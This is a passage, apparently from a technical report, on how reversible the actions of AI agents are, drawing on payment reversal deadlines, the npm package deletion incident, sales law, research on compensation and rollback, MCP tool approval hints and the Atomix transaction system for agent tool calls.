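A registry can also keep an action reversible by blocking later changes that would interfere with undoing it. npm learned this from its own mistake, according to its *Incident report* (2018). On 6 January 2018, an employee mistook the user floatdrop for a spammer and deleted the account and its 102 packages. Staff restored 91 of them within 96 minutes of the deletion. The other 11 took almost three and a half hours because other users had meanwhile published packages under those names, and npm had to clean these up and inspect their contents.

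Ten of the 11 replacement packages were exact copies of the missing code, and the other contained text from the Bible. Any of them could have been malicious, and projects that depended on the old name would have installed it. npm responded by blocking other users from reusing a deleted name for 24 hours, which gave its staff a day to reverse a mistaken deletion before anyone else could take the name.

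People who install packages can also choose to wait before using a new release. Willison lists several installers, including npm's own, that added or extended a setting between December 2025 and April 2026 to refuse any release younger than a chosen age. If most programmers chose three days, an author who spotted a mistake within npm's 72-hour window could usually delete the package before anybody relied on it, though the mirrors would still have their copies. But faults that show up only when somebody uses the code, like the missing flat numbers, would stay hidden until the wait was over, so the setting would delay their discovery by as much as it delayed people relying on the package.

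## Payments and purchases with deadlines for reversal

Payment systems, like package registries, set deadlines for reversal, and an operator can look up most of them before an agent makes a payment. The deadlines range from hours to more than a year, depending on the system and what went wrong. Some are only upper limits, because the money may be unrecoverable long before the deadline if the recipient has spent it.

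### Rights to take money back and requests for its return

In a credit transfer, the payer's bank sends the money, as when a company pays wages. In a direct debit, the payee's bank collects the money from the payer's account with the payer's permission, as when an electricity company collects a bill. Payers generally have much stronger rights to reverse a direct debit than a credit transfer.

American banks make both kinds of transfer through the Automated Clearing House (ACH) network, whose rules are set by an association called Nacha. If a company collects money from a consumer's account without permission, the consumer can sign a statement saying so, and the consumer's bank must put the money back. According to Nacha's *Return Efficiencies* (2026), a consultation that reprints the current rules, the bank can return the debit until about 60 calendar days after the banks settle the payment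 between them. A business that disputes a debit has only two banking days, which exclude weekends and federal holidays. After that, its bank can return the debit only if the bank that collected the money agrees.

Someone who *sent* money by mistake has a narrower remedy called a reversing entry, which is available only for certain errors and only for five banking days after settlement.

The standard direct debit scheme in the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA) is more generous. A payer can have any payment refunded within eight weeks without giving a reason, and has 13 months to claim a refund if the payment was unauthorised, according to the European Payments Council's *SEPA Direct Debit (SDD)*. The payment company GoCardless notes that under the separate scheme for payments between businesses, payers can claim refunds only for unauthorised debits.

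Cardholders usually have a few months to dispute a payment. ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa* lists 120 days for fraud and for errors such as a wrong amount, but 75 days for problems with the card's authorisation. If goods never arrive, the 120 days start on the last date the cardholder expected them and end no later than 540 days after the payment, according to Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language*. The merchant can contest a dispute, so a cardholder who files in time may still lose.

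FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, gives the sender no right to take money back. Recipients can use the money immediately, at any hour. The sender's bank can ask for it back. Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) advises asking within 60 calendar days but sets no such limit for reports of fraud. The recipient's bank can agree, return part of the money, refuse or investigate. It should normally answer by the end of the next business day, or within ten business days if it investigates.

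| Payment | Time limit | Can the other side refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| ACH credit, sent in error | Five banking days after settlement, for listed errors | Yes, the recipient's bank may return the reversal |
| ACH debit, unauthorised, from a consumer | 60 calendar days after settlement | Not if the claim is valid and on time |
| ACH debit, unauthorised, from a business | Two banking days after settlement | Not if the claim is valid and on time |
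| SEPA direct debit, standard scheme | Eight weeks for any reason, 13 months if unauthorised | Not in the first eight weeks |
| Visa card payment | Usually 120 days | Yes, the merchant can contest it |
| FedNow transfer | 60 calendar days, as a guideline | Yes |

Consumers have a right to repayment on an ACH claim if they make it within 60 days, while FedNow only advises requesting voluntary repayment within that time.

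American consumer law adds another 60-day period, which starts when the bank sends the statement that lists the transfer. This period mainly determines who bears later losses. Wolters Kluwer's *Consumer's Liability for Unauthorized Transfers* explains that a consumer who reports too late is liable for further unauthorised transfers that a timely report would have prevented. If no card or other means of access was lost or stolen, the consumer is liable only for those later transfers, so the bank may have to bear a loss that it can no longer recover through the ACH network.

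### A mistaken invoice payment, day by day

Suppose the online shop owes a packaging supplier $1,840, but its agent misreads the invoice and pays $18,400 by ACH credit. The agent prepares the payment on Monday, which settles on Tuesday, and there are no bank holidays.

On Monday, the shop can still stop the payment if its bank hasn't yet passed it to the ACH operator, the central facility that sorts payments between banks. Stopping it then undoes it exactly, because nothing has happened outside the shop and its bank. Once the operator receives the payment, neither the shop nor its bank has a right to recall it, according to EPCOR's *ACH Quick Reference Guide for Corporate Users*, which summarises the 2026 rules. The operator may receive it within hours. If the agent had chosen same-day payment, the operator's cutoffs would have been 10:30 a.m., 2:45 p.m. and 4:45 p.m. Eastern time.

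The supplier can withdraw the money on Tuesday, starting at 9 a.m. if its bank received the payment by 5 p.m. on Monday. The shop now needs a reversing entry, which takes $18,400 back out of the supplier's account. The supplier doesn't have to agree, but the shop must make a reasonable attempt to notify it by the day the reversal settles. Increase's *ACH Reversals* explains that a reversal is another transfer, so the supplier's bank can return it too. The reversal compensates for the first payment, and both transfers stay on the record.

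The reversal must also be for the same amount as the original payment, according to Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement*, so the shop can't collect only the extra $16,560. It has to take back all $18,400 and then pay the correct $1,840. If the supplier's account holds only $17,000, the supplier's bank may return the whole reversal for insufficient funds, even though the balance would cover the overpayment.

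The deadline is the following Tuesday, the fifth banking day after settlement. With ordinary next-day settlement, a shop has to send the first reversal by Thursday to be sure of having time for a second attempt. A reversal sent on Thursday settles on Friday and can come back unpaid as late as Tuesday morning. The shop may try again, but according to The Clearing House's *Payments Pulse* (2021), the new attempt must also reach the supplier's bank within the original five days, so it would have to go out as a same-day payment. If the first reversal settles on Monday, it may not come back until Wednesday, after the deadline.

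From Wednesday of the second week, the shop's bank can only ask for the money back. The supplier's bank "may, but is not obligated to" return it. Nacha's *Risk Management Topics*, a set of rule changes from October 2024, allows the shop's bank to ask for any reason and requires the supplier's bank to report its decision or progress within ten banking days. If the shop sends a late reversal anyway, the supplier's bank can return it as improper. Nacha can fine a participant up to $500,000 for wilful or reckless violations that involve at least 500 payments, or several payments worth at least $500,000 in total. An agent that repeatedly sent late reversals to fix a batch of mistakes could make the problem considerably worse.

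Suppose the supplier spends most of the money on the first Wednesday. A reversal sent on Thursday would probably fail even though it was well within the deadline. The shop would still have a claim against the supplier, which may repay the money or deduct it from later invoices. If the supplier refuses, the shop has to go to court. American and English courts may reduce the claim if the recipient honestly relied on the payment and spent money it would otherwise have kept, but a supplier that received ten times the amount on its own invoice would struggle to argue this. The people the supplier paid normally keep what they received.

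### Mistakes that a reversing entry does not cover

The ACH rules allow reversals for a duplicate payment, the wrong recipient, the wrong amount, certain wrong dates and one situation involving final wages. Whether a payment qualifies depends mostly on what the payer intended. The misread invoice should qualify, because the shop never intended to pay $18,400.

An agent might instead pay the right amount for boxes that turn out to be defective. Nacha treats this as a dispute for the buyer and seller to settle, so the shop has no right to reverse the payment, even on the first day.

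The reversal rules also don't cover payments made on forged invoices. Nacha proposed letting payers reverse credits they sent because of fraud in *ACH Risk Management Proposals 2023* (2023), but the October 2024 changes didn't include this. Those changes gave the receiving bank more freedom to return or hold suspicious payments, but didn't require it to do either. Labeling an agent's invoice payments "reversible for five banking days" would therefore be misleading, because the period applies only to some of the mistakes the agent might make.

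### Goods that somebody else has bought

Under an older rule in sales law, the right to undo a sale has no fixed deadline and depends on what other people have done. If a buyer obtains goods by fraud, the seller can usually cancel the sale and recover them, but loses that right once the fraudster sells them to someone who pays for them in good faith. In the United Kingdom, this rule is in section 23 of the Sale of Goods Act 1979. The American version, section 2-403 of the Uniform Commercial Code, applies even if the fraudster lied about their identity or paid with a cheque that bounced.

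The English Court of Appeal applied the rule in *Lewis v Averay* in 1971. Lewis sold his car to a man who claimed to be the actor Richard Greene, showed him a film studio pass and paid with a cheque from a stolen chequebook. By the time Lewis learned that the cheque was worthless, the man had sold the car to Averay. The court held that Lewis had intended to sell the car to the man in front of him, so the sale was valid until Lewis cancelled it. Because he hadn't done so before Averay bought the car in good faith, Averay kept it.

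Both students were innocent, and one of them had to bear the loss. Lord Denning, one of the judges, reasoned that Lewis had made the fraud possible by letting the man leave with the car. Protecting the later buyer is also practical, because if an undiscovered fraud could undo any later sale, people buying a second-hand car would have to investigate how each previous owner had acquired it. Lewis could still sue the fraudster, but that claim was worth little unless someone could find him and he had money.

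This protection usually doesn't cover honest buyers of stolen goods, who have to give them back because the owner never agreed to sell them. The rule concerns fraud, so it doesn't give sellers a general right to cancel mistaken sales. If a shop's agent sells a camera too cheaply, the shop usually can't cancel the completed sale unless the buyer knew about the error.

If an agent releases a camera to a fraudster, the shop can lose the right to recover it once the fraudster resells it to an honest buyer, unless the shop has already cancelled the sale. The shop may have a year to cancel or only an hour. npm can count the public packages that depend on a package before it lets the author delete it, but a shop can't look up whether an honest buyer has the camera, so it can only cancel quickly. English courts have accepted a prompt report to the police as a cancellation when the fraudster had disappeared,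 so noticing the fraud a day earlier can determine who owns the camera.

### New protocols for payments by agents

Four major standards for payments by AI agents emerged in about a year, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026), notes from a meeting in June. Much of this work concerns how to prove that a person authorised a payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses digitally signed records called mandates as proof. tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026) describes three, which record what the user asked for, what the agent put in the basket and what the merchant will charge. Comparing the mandates should show whether the agent exceeded the user's limit.

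That evidence can help settle a dispute, but it doesn't return any money. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) lists refundability and a price limit among the conditions a user can record in AP2. A user could tell an agent to buy only refundable plane tickets, for example, but the refund would still depend on the airline's terms and deadline.

Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) reports that disputes over agents' card purchases follow the ordinary rules for purchases made without the card present. Under those rules, the merchant usually bears the loss from a fraudulent payment. The outcome is less clear when a customer willingly gives an agent access to a card and the agent buys the wrong thing. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, says the first question is whether the agent stayed within the authority the customer gave it, and noted in October 2025 that courts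 had not yet applied this part of the law to autonomous AI systems. The customer's bank may not have the evidence to answer that question. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

American Express has committed to covering erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. This protects the customer's money, but the purchase may still stand, and the merchant may already have shipped the goods. Nacha's new fraud-monitoring rules for 2026 require banks to look harder for suspicious transfers, but American Banker's *New Nacha fraud rules to take effect in 2026* notes that they don't change who bears the loss under federal law.

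The choice of payment method may matter more than any of these rules. Another of the four standards, x402, comes from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. The sender of a cryptocurrency payment normally can't reverse it once the network has confirmed it, and has to ask the recipient to return the money. So if an agent can pay the same bill by card or through x402, its choice determines whether recovery remains possible for months or for almost no time. A single label on a "pay bill" tool would hide this difference, so an approval gate should check the payment method as well as the amount.

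### What a known deadline gives an approval gate

When a payment has a fixed deadline for reversal, the agent's operator knows in advance the last safe moment for review at an approval gate, which is mostly not true in the other cases. In the ACH example, that moment is just before the shop's bank passes Monday's payments to the ACH operator. A person could check all of the agent's payments together shortly before then, and the agent could work on other tasks in the meantime. Anyone who compared the invoice with the payment would have a good chance of catching the extra zero while the shop could still cancel the payment.

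The five-day reversal period is a poor basis for the same arrangement, because a reversal that the shop sends on time still fails if the supplier no longer has the money. The eight-week refund on a standard SEPA direct debit is more dependable, because the payer's own bank credits the payer immediately and the banking system then reclaims the money from the merchant. A reviewer in week seven can still get the payment back even if the merchant has spent it, though the payer still owes the merchant for any properly ordered goods.

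Operators also have to keep the deadlines current. In May 2026, Nacha proposed moving the deadline for some ACH returns from the morning of the second banking day after settlement to the end of the first, starting in September 2028.

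## Effects that outsiders have already acted on

A bank can return a mistaken payment in full, but that doesn't undo what the recipient did because of it. If the packaging supplier hires a temporary worker because it received the $18,400, a reversing entry recovers the money but doesn't end the worker's contract. Offers, invitations and published prices cause the same problem, and they often have no deadline for withdrawal.

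Artem Trofimov and Boris Novikov catalogue problems of this kind in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, published in September 2026. In one example, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget, so the agent abandons the trip. It cancels the hotel but can't get a refund for the flight, so the user pays for a flight that nobody will take.

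### A record of effects and their dependents

Trofimov and Novikov describe a task as a list of events. The agent attempts an action, the action has an effect outside the agent's own software, and the agent eventually finishes or abandons the task. An effect *survives* unless a compensation neutralises it. They judge a task by whether its surviving effects fit the way it ended.

The list also records dependents. The entry dep(*x* ← *e*) means that somebody produced effect *x* after observing effect *e*. For example, *e* might be an offer and *x* a purchase that the recipient made after reading it. The offer didn't necessarily cause the purchase, so the list may include some purchases that would have happened anyway.

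Some of the events happen where the agent's software can't observe them, such as in a supplier's office. An operator's log therefore contains only part of the full list, which is a way to reason about a task.

Three of the catalogue's eight patterns of failure, or anomalies, involve people or programs that see or rely on an effect before it is final. The other five are an effect that happens twice, a finished task that lacks an effect it needed, a compensation for an action that may never have taken effect, an abandoned task that leaves an effect behind, and two tasks that make conflicting changes to the same thing.

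### An effect released too early

A company's agent is recruiting, and a manager has to approve each appointment:

1. The agent sends the candidate an offer letter.
2. The manager is still considering the appointment.
3. The manager refuses it.

Trofimov and Novikov use the term *premature externalization* for cases where an agent releases something while a decision that could overturn it is still pending. For example, an agent might send a job candidate an offer letter before a manager has decided whether to approve the offer. If the manager rejects it, the company can withdraw the letter, and little harm is done if the candidate hasn't opened it yet. But the candidate may already have resigned from another job, and this becomes more likely the longer the manager takes. The company may have to withdraw the letter even if nobody discovers a mistake, because the manager was always free to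 reject the offer.

In their scheme, early release is an anomaly only for a system that is supposed to hold back any effect that might later be undone. Some other systems deliberately act early and compensate later.

An agent can often avoid the problem by finding out more before it acts. In the trip example, quotes for the flight and the hotel would have shown a total of €1,600 before the agent bought either. The agent can also use an expiring hold, such as a seat that the airline keeps for the customer until 6 p.m., so that it knows exactly how long it can back out for free.

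### A finished action that rests on a withdrawn one

Agents sometimes try several approaches to a task in parallel and keep the one that works best. Suppose an agent is organising a meeting in this way:

1. In the first approach, the agent reserves a room.
2. In the second approach, it sees that reservation and sends out invitations naming the room.
3. It chooses the second approach and abandons the first.
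4. It cleans up after the first approach by cancelling the reservation.

The guests now have invitations to a room that the company no longer holds. Trofimov and Novikov call this *contaminated speculation* and compare it to a database program reading a value that another program later withdraws. The invitations were wrong from the moment the agent cancelled the room, so the harm doesn't depend on whether it can recall them.

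The reservation was always easy to cancel. Cancelling it would have been harmless before the invitations went out, but doing so afterward caused the damage. An exemption for reversible actions would probably have covered making the reservation, and a cleanup routine might well cancel it without asking anyone.

The operator can address this because its own agent made the reservation and sent the invitations. If the software records that the invitations depend on the reservation, it can delay them until the reservation is certain, or keep the reservation when the agent drops the first approach. Trofimov and Novikov use the term *commit sphere* for the smallest set of effects that must become final together, in this case the reservation and the invitations. If the software fails to record the dependency, the agent can still send the guests a correction.

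### Phantom compensation

Suppose the online shop's agent mistakenly offers a supplier a contract for 10,000 printed boxes. The full list of events might run as follows:

1. The supplier receives the offer.
2. The supplier buys cardboard to fill the order.
3. The agent withdraws the offer, and the supplier accepts the withdrawal.
4. The supplier still has the cardboard.

Withdrawing the offer cancels it but doesn't undo the supplier's purchase of cardboard. Trofimov and Novikov call this *phantom compensation*. The shop's log contains only the offer and its withdrawal, so it looks just like the log of a successful undo. The same thing can happen without a person reacting to the offer, since the supplier may have its own agent that buys cardboard within seconds.

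In contaminated speculation, the operator's own agent produced the effect and can try to repair it. But the shop didn't buy the cardboard, may never hear about it and can't return it. Better record-keeping inside the shop would not help. Trofimov and Novikov therefore treat an outside reaction as a limit on compensation in general, and the only remedy they see is to prevent such reactions by controlling who can observe the effect and when.

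The more suppliers receive an offer, and the longer it stands, the more likely it is that one has acted on it. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of acting in any hour, independently of the others. If the agent writes to one supplier and withdraws the offer after an hour, the chance that nobody has acted is 98%. If it writes to ten suppliers and withdraws the offer after a day, the chance is below 1%.

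The shop could also learn about the cardboard and pay for it. A contract might set a cancellation fee in advance, which would limit the cost of withdrawing. Payment may satisfy everyone, but it makes the offer compensable rather than reversible, and it requires an agreement with whoever reacts. The shop has no such agreement with a competitor that sees its new price and lowers its own. None of the six agent systems that Trofimov and Novikov compared controls outside reactions, not even Atomix and Cordon, which hold back some effects until a task is settled.

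### Negotiations, where acting comes before knowing

Holding effects back doesn't work for every task. An agent that negotiates for a user can't find out whether the other side will accept €90 without offering €90. A price quote or a trial run is no substitute, because the other side can only respond to an offer it has seen. Trofimov and Novikov accept that in such cases the best achievable guarantee may be that the agent can compensate for its effects if the talks fail.

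This is a good argument against forbidding agents to send anything they might later withdraw, since that rule would prevent all negotiation. But it doesn't make the offers reversible. Once a seller knows that the user would pay €90, they will still know it after the agent withdraws the offer, and they may hold out for at least that much next time. The operator can still limit what the agent reveals, for example by having it approach one seller at a time with offers that expire the same day.

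### Compensating when other work depends on the mistake

Database researchers were studying how to protect programs that depend on a change long before AI agents existed. The standard method is to let programs read only committed data, meaning changes that the database treats as permanent. If a program could read a change before it was committed, cancelling the change would also mean cancelling that program's work, then the work of any program that had read its results, and so on. Database researchers call this *cascading aborts*.

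A job can reasonably wait for another job's data to be final when that takes a fraction of a second, but not when it takes all afternoon. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) therefore studies how to undo a job without also undoing the jobs it has affected. Its model allows several kinds of correct compensation, from an ordinary undo to a procedure written for one application.

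Such a procedure can sometimes repair a dependent directly. Suppose an agent records a $550 order that nobody placed, and a slow nightly report then gives the average of the ten recorded orders as $100. Deleting the order leaves the report wrong. Instead of running the whole report again, the compensation can correct the average:

(10 × 100 − 550) / 9 = 50

This works because whoever wrote the compensation knew that the report drew on the false order and how it used the figure. If a manager read the report and doubled the advertising budget in response, no formula can calculate what the budget should be now.

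Whether a compensation has succeeded can depend on the standard used. Suppose an agent wrongly books the last five seats on a flight, the airline turns away a family of three, and the agent then cancels the booking. Five seats are free again, and the airline's records are in order. The strict standard, used in the bank balance examples, requires the state that the later events would have produced without the mistake. The compensation fails that standard because the family would have had three of those seats. It meets a looser standard that requires only that the result obey a chosen rule, such as never selling more tickets than there are seats.

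The family doesn't appear in the list of bookings because the mistake stopped them from booking. An operator who looks for people affected by the agent's action only in records that refer to it would miss everyone who was refused something because of it.

*Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a survey by Colombo and Pace, describes when an operator has to switch from undoing an action to compensating for it. A bookshop can undo its handling of an order while the order is still within its own computers. Once it asks a shipping company to deliver the books, it can only request a cancellation. The customer may have to pay a fee if the request arrives in time, and gets an apology if it doesn't. The survey calls this switch an *interaction commitment*.

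### The domino effect

Undoing one program's work can force others to undo theirs even when the mistake never reached them. The computer scientist Brian Randell named this the *domino effect* in 1975. Randell and Xu (2025) explain in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* that a single error can make several interacting programs lose all their ability to recover if they haven't coordinated their recovery plans.

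Suppose the online shop runs three programs. The price program sends prices to the stock program, which sends stock levels to the advert program, which sends click counts back to the price program. Each saves snapshots on its own schedule.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | All three programs start, each with a saved copy of its initial state |
| 9:10 | The advert program sends a click count to the price program |
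| 9:15 | The stock program sends a stock level to the advert program |
| 9:20 | The price program saves a snapshot |
| 9:25 | The price program sends a price to the stock program |
| 9:30 | The advert program saves a snapshot |
| 9:35 | The advert program sends a click count to the price program |
| 9:40 | The stock program saves a snapshot |
| 9:45 | The stock program sends a stock level to the advert program |
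| 9:50 | The price program saves a snapshot |
| 9:55 | The price program sends a price to the stock program |

At 9:52 the price program reads a wrong exchange rate, so it sends a wrong price at 9:55. Somebody notices at 10:00 and restores the program's latest snapshot. When a program goes back to a time before it sent a message, the recipient also has to go back to a time before the message arrived. Otherwise the recipient would rely on a message that the sender has no record of sending.

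1. The price program returns to 9:50, which cancels its 9:55 message.
2. The stock program has to return to a time before 9:55. Its latest snapshot is from 9:40, so this cancels its 9:45 message.
3. The advert program has to return to a time before 9:45. It goes back to 9:30, which cancels its 9:35 message.
4. The price program's 9:50 snapshot includes the click count from 9:35, so it has to go back further, to 9:20. This cancels its 9:25 message.
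5. The stock program has nothing saved from before 9:25 except its initial state, so it returns to 9:00, which cancels its 9:15 message.
6. The advert program returns to 9:00, which cancels its 9:10 message.
7. The price program's 9:20 snapshot includes the click count from 9:10, so it returns to 9:00 as well.

Somebody noticed the mistake after eight minutes, but the three programs lost an hour's work. Two programs are enough to cause a chain like this. *Recovery Blocks for Communicating* (Velardi, 1983) describes a pair that repeatedly force each other to roll back.

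Most of this loss was avoidable, because only the 9:55 message contained a wrong price. The stock level from 9:45 was correct, and the stock program withdrew it only because its nearest snapshot was too old. If the program had also kept a log of what it received, it could have restored the 9:40 snapshot and repeated its work up to 9:55, including the same 9:45 message. The advert program would not have had to do anything. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues) describes such methods, which combine snapshots with a log of the unpredictable events between them. For an AI agent, the log would have to include the language model's outputs, because the model might produce different ones the second time.

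Randell's own remedy was the *conversation*, in which programs that work together also recover together. If the shop's three programs had all saved their states at 9:50, with no messages in transit, they could all have returned to 9:50. According to Colombo and Pace, a conversation ends with a test of the programs' results, and if they pass, the programs discard the data they would need to go back. If the test doesn't catch a mistake, such as the missing flat numbers, the programs can no longer undo it this way.

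Both remedies require the operator to control every program involved. If the advert program had emailed customers about the last ten jackets at 9:47, the shop could restore all three programs to their 9:00 state, but the customers would still have the email and might already have bought the jackets.

### What tool labels leave out

An approval gate could take dependents into account if tools came with information about those dependents. To see what information tools provide, Trofimov and Novikov collected the MCP hints, the four optional labels described earlier, from servers in the protocol's official registry on 27 July 2026. They queried 9,234 servers that offered remote access, and 4,838 of these returned a total of 98,291 tools. They didn't run any of the tools, so the census covers only what developers declare about them.

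Developers had set the destructive hint on 65.8% of the tools, but mostly on tools also labeled read-only, where the hint doesn't apply. Only 12.9% of all tools had a destructive hint that applied, and 3.1% were declared destructive. The true share of destructive tools may well be higher, because many tools had no hints.

Pipeworx published 44,227 of the tools (45%) and set all four hints on every one. This makes the hints look more widely used than they are, but it hardly changes the figures for destructive tools.

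| | All tools | Without Pipeworx |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| Destructive hint that applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Even a complete and accurate set of hints would omit what matters most here, which is whether a compensation exists, how long it would work and who may come to depend on the effect. The open-world hint comes closest because it marks tools that deal with outside parties, but it is the same for a web search as for an offer to twenty suppliers. Developers can explain a compensation in a tool's written description, but each will do this differently, so an approval gate can't easily apply one rule to every tool.

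Most applications don't use even the destructive hint. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 popular open-source applications and toolkits that connect models to MCP tools. In 39, setting the hint didn't change whether the user had to approve an ordinary call. By default, 32 had no approval step.

The tools themselves rarely make up for this by requiring the user's confirmation. Yao and colleagues estimated from a sample of 1,000 code repositories that 90% of destructive tools run without any server-side confirmation, with a plausible range of 82% to 95%. They count a tool as destructive if it can send messages, move money, or irreversibly delete or overwrite data, so their figure includes many of the actions that outsiders respond to.

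They also paired a sample of these destructive tools with each of the 25 applications among the 41. In 60.7% of the pairs, the call would go ahead without enforced human approval. If every application asked before using any tool not labeled read-only or non-destructive, this share would fall to 5.4%. But users would also see many more needless prompts. For tools that looked destructive but weren't, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

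That rule would still exempt an email tool whose developer labeled it non-destructive, as MCP's definition allows. The user would get no prompt before the email went out, and after that the operator could no longer control who read it.

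## Systems that delay effects or recheck whether they can be undone

An operator can sometimes control when outsiders first see an effect, but not what they do with it. Two agent systems, Atomix and Cordon, hold some effects back until a task is settled. They build on an old rule from fault-tolerant computing, the design of systems that keep working when parts fail. POLAR instead checks, just before a call runs, whether the call can be undone.

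### Output commit

In 2002, Elnozahy and colleagues surveyed how programs that exchange messages can recover from crashes. A crashed program can restart from its latest snapshot and repeat the work it lost, but a printer can't unprint a page, and a cash machine can't recover money it has dispensed. So before a program sends output to the outside world, it has to make sure it could recover the state that produced it, whatever fails next. Engineers call this the *output commit* problem.

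Suppose a bank's program saves a snapshot at 9:00, deducts $100 from an account at 9:01, dispenses the cash and crashes. It restarts from the snapshot, which still shows the $100 in the account, even though the customer already has the cash. The program can avoid this by saving a record of the withdrawal to disk before it dispenses anything. Elnozahy and colleagues note that such precautions delay output to the outside world and slow the program down.

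Database designers have a similar rule for transactions, which are groups of actions that take effect together or not at all. *The Transaction Concept*, a set of lecture slides on a paper by the database researcher Jim Gray, distinguishes protected actions from real ones. The system logs protected actions so that it can undo them, and defers real actions, such as dispensing cash, until the transaction commits.

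Output commit protects against crashes but not against bad decisions. If the bank's program deducts the $100 from the wrong customer's account, it will still save that record and then dispense the cash.

Recovery is also harder for agents than for ordinary programs. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, explains that when an agent restarts from a snapshot, its language model may word a repeated request slightly differently. An outside service may then treat a repeated payment as a new one and charge the customer twice.

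### How Atomix settles a group of actions

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, apply transactions to agents' tool calls. Their system works with an orchestrator, the program that runs one or more agents and passes on their calls. A group of calls goes through four stages:

1. The orchestrator opens a transaction for calls that belong together, such as the bookings for one trip. A small piece of code around each tool, called an adapter, records what each call reads and what it may change.
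2. When every call in the group has returned or been cancelled, the orchestrator seals the transaction. Nothing can join it after that, and Atomix aborts the whole group if a late call tries to.
3. Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive.
4. Atomix commits the transaction or aborts it.

Sealing has to come before waiting because Atomix can't check for conflicts until it has the full list of resources that the group touches.

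To decide when the wait is over, Atomix numbers the work in order and keeps a marker, called a frontier, for each resource. The orchestrator moves a resource's frontier up to a number only when all lower-numbered transactions that touch the resource have committed or aborted. If *e* is a transaction's number, the transaction can commit only when

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e* for every resource *r* that it read or may change.

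Suppose transaction 7 cancels order A, transaction 8 changes the delivery address on order A, and transaction 9 changes the address on order B. Transaction 8 has to wait for transaction 7, but transaction 9 doesn't have to wait for either. Once the cancellation commits, Atomix detects that transaction 8 relied on an outdated version of order A. It aborts transaction 8 and retries it from the current state, so the agent doesn't send a cancelled order to a new address.

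Mohammadi and colleagues tested this kind of conflict with four agents working on the same orders. When the system locked an order only during each call, it committed about five conflicting changes per run. Atomix committed none in 100 runs.

The protection depends on the orchestrator moving the frontiers correctly. When the researchers made it move one too early, all 200 trials committed in the wrong order, and when they stopped it from moving the frontier at all, all 200 got stuck. Atomix tracks only the calls that go through its adapters, so if a colleague edits the order directly in the shop's software, Atomix has no record of the change.

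### Three ways to treat an effect

Atomix treats an effect according to a label in the tool's adapter:

| Label | During the task | On commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Runs at once | Stays in place | Atomix runs a compensation |
| Bufferable | Waits in a staging area | Atomix applies it | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Waits at the adapter | Atomix releases it | Atomix discards it |

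"Reversible" here covers exact undos, such as restoring a file, and actions that cost something to take back, such as a hotel booking with a cancellation fee. Writing to a local file can be bufferable, meaning it can be delayed, because nobody needs the new contents until the task is finished. Emails and money transfers are irreversible.

Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate the labels with a holiday booking. An agent has to reserve a hotel, a rental car and a flight, then email the traveller a confirmation. The reservations run immediately and return real confirmations, so the agent can plan around them. The adapter holds the email and returns a reply that the message is queued.

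If all three reservations succeed and the transaction commits, Atomix sends the traveller the confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the car and then the hotel, and discards the email. The traveller may still owe the hotel a fee, and Atomix reports leftover effects like this to the operator as unresolved.

Delaying several irreversible effects can't guarantee that either all of them happen or none do. If a transaction sends two emails and the second fails after the first has gone out, Atomix can only retry, stop and record which one was sent. Preventing this would require the two mail services to coordinate, which ordinary services don't do.

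### What the tests of Atomix measured

The main test used retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated customer service requests. The researchers ran 30 tasks for each recovery method with the language model GPT-4.1, and gave every tool call a 30% chance of a fault. In one type of fault, the tool does its work but the reply gets lost, so the agent can't tell whether to try again. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task without leaving behind duplicates, stray effects or failed compensations.

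A separate test measured whether each method could stop an email that should not go out. It covered five reasons for aborting a task, such as a failed tool or a timeout, with 100 trials each.

| Method | Clean success on retail tasks | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 |
| Restoring a snapshot and replaying | 53% | 200 |
| Saga-style compensation | 7% | 400 |
| Provisional actions with a later confirmation | 3% | 0 |
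| Locks with a log and rollback | 3% | 0 |
| No protection | 0% | 500 |

The very low scores are less surprising given that, at a 30% fault rate, a task with eight tool calls has only about a 6% chance (0.7 to the power 8) of running without a fault. A method that can't recover reliably will therefore fail almost every time. At a 10% fault rate, Atomix scored 73% and the unprotected agent 27%.

Atomix and replaying from a snapshot differed by one task out of 30, which is not statistically significant. The difference was still within the range of chance in a larger comparison at a 10% fault rate, with 114 runs each and some harder tasks (59% against 54%). The difference was much clearer in the email test, because replaying a task can send the same message again. Compensation did even worse, because a sent email can't be undone.

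Mohammadi and colleagues chose the fault rates to stress the methods rather than to match real services, and wrote their own versions of the rival methods. All the methods sent all 500 valid emails. The two rival methods that, like Atomix, sent no invalid emails needed about 30 to 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

The email result depends on the email tool having the right label. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the tool, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out. In Atomix, the label determines whether an action waits rather than whether it can skip approval, but a person still has to assign the label correctly in advance.

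A delay also doesn't prevent mistakes of judgment unless a person or a program uses it to look for them. In another test, the agent made 22 changes that broke the rules of the task, and Atomix committed all of them. Adding a check of the content before commit stopped all 22.

### Reversible effects that outsiders see early

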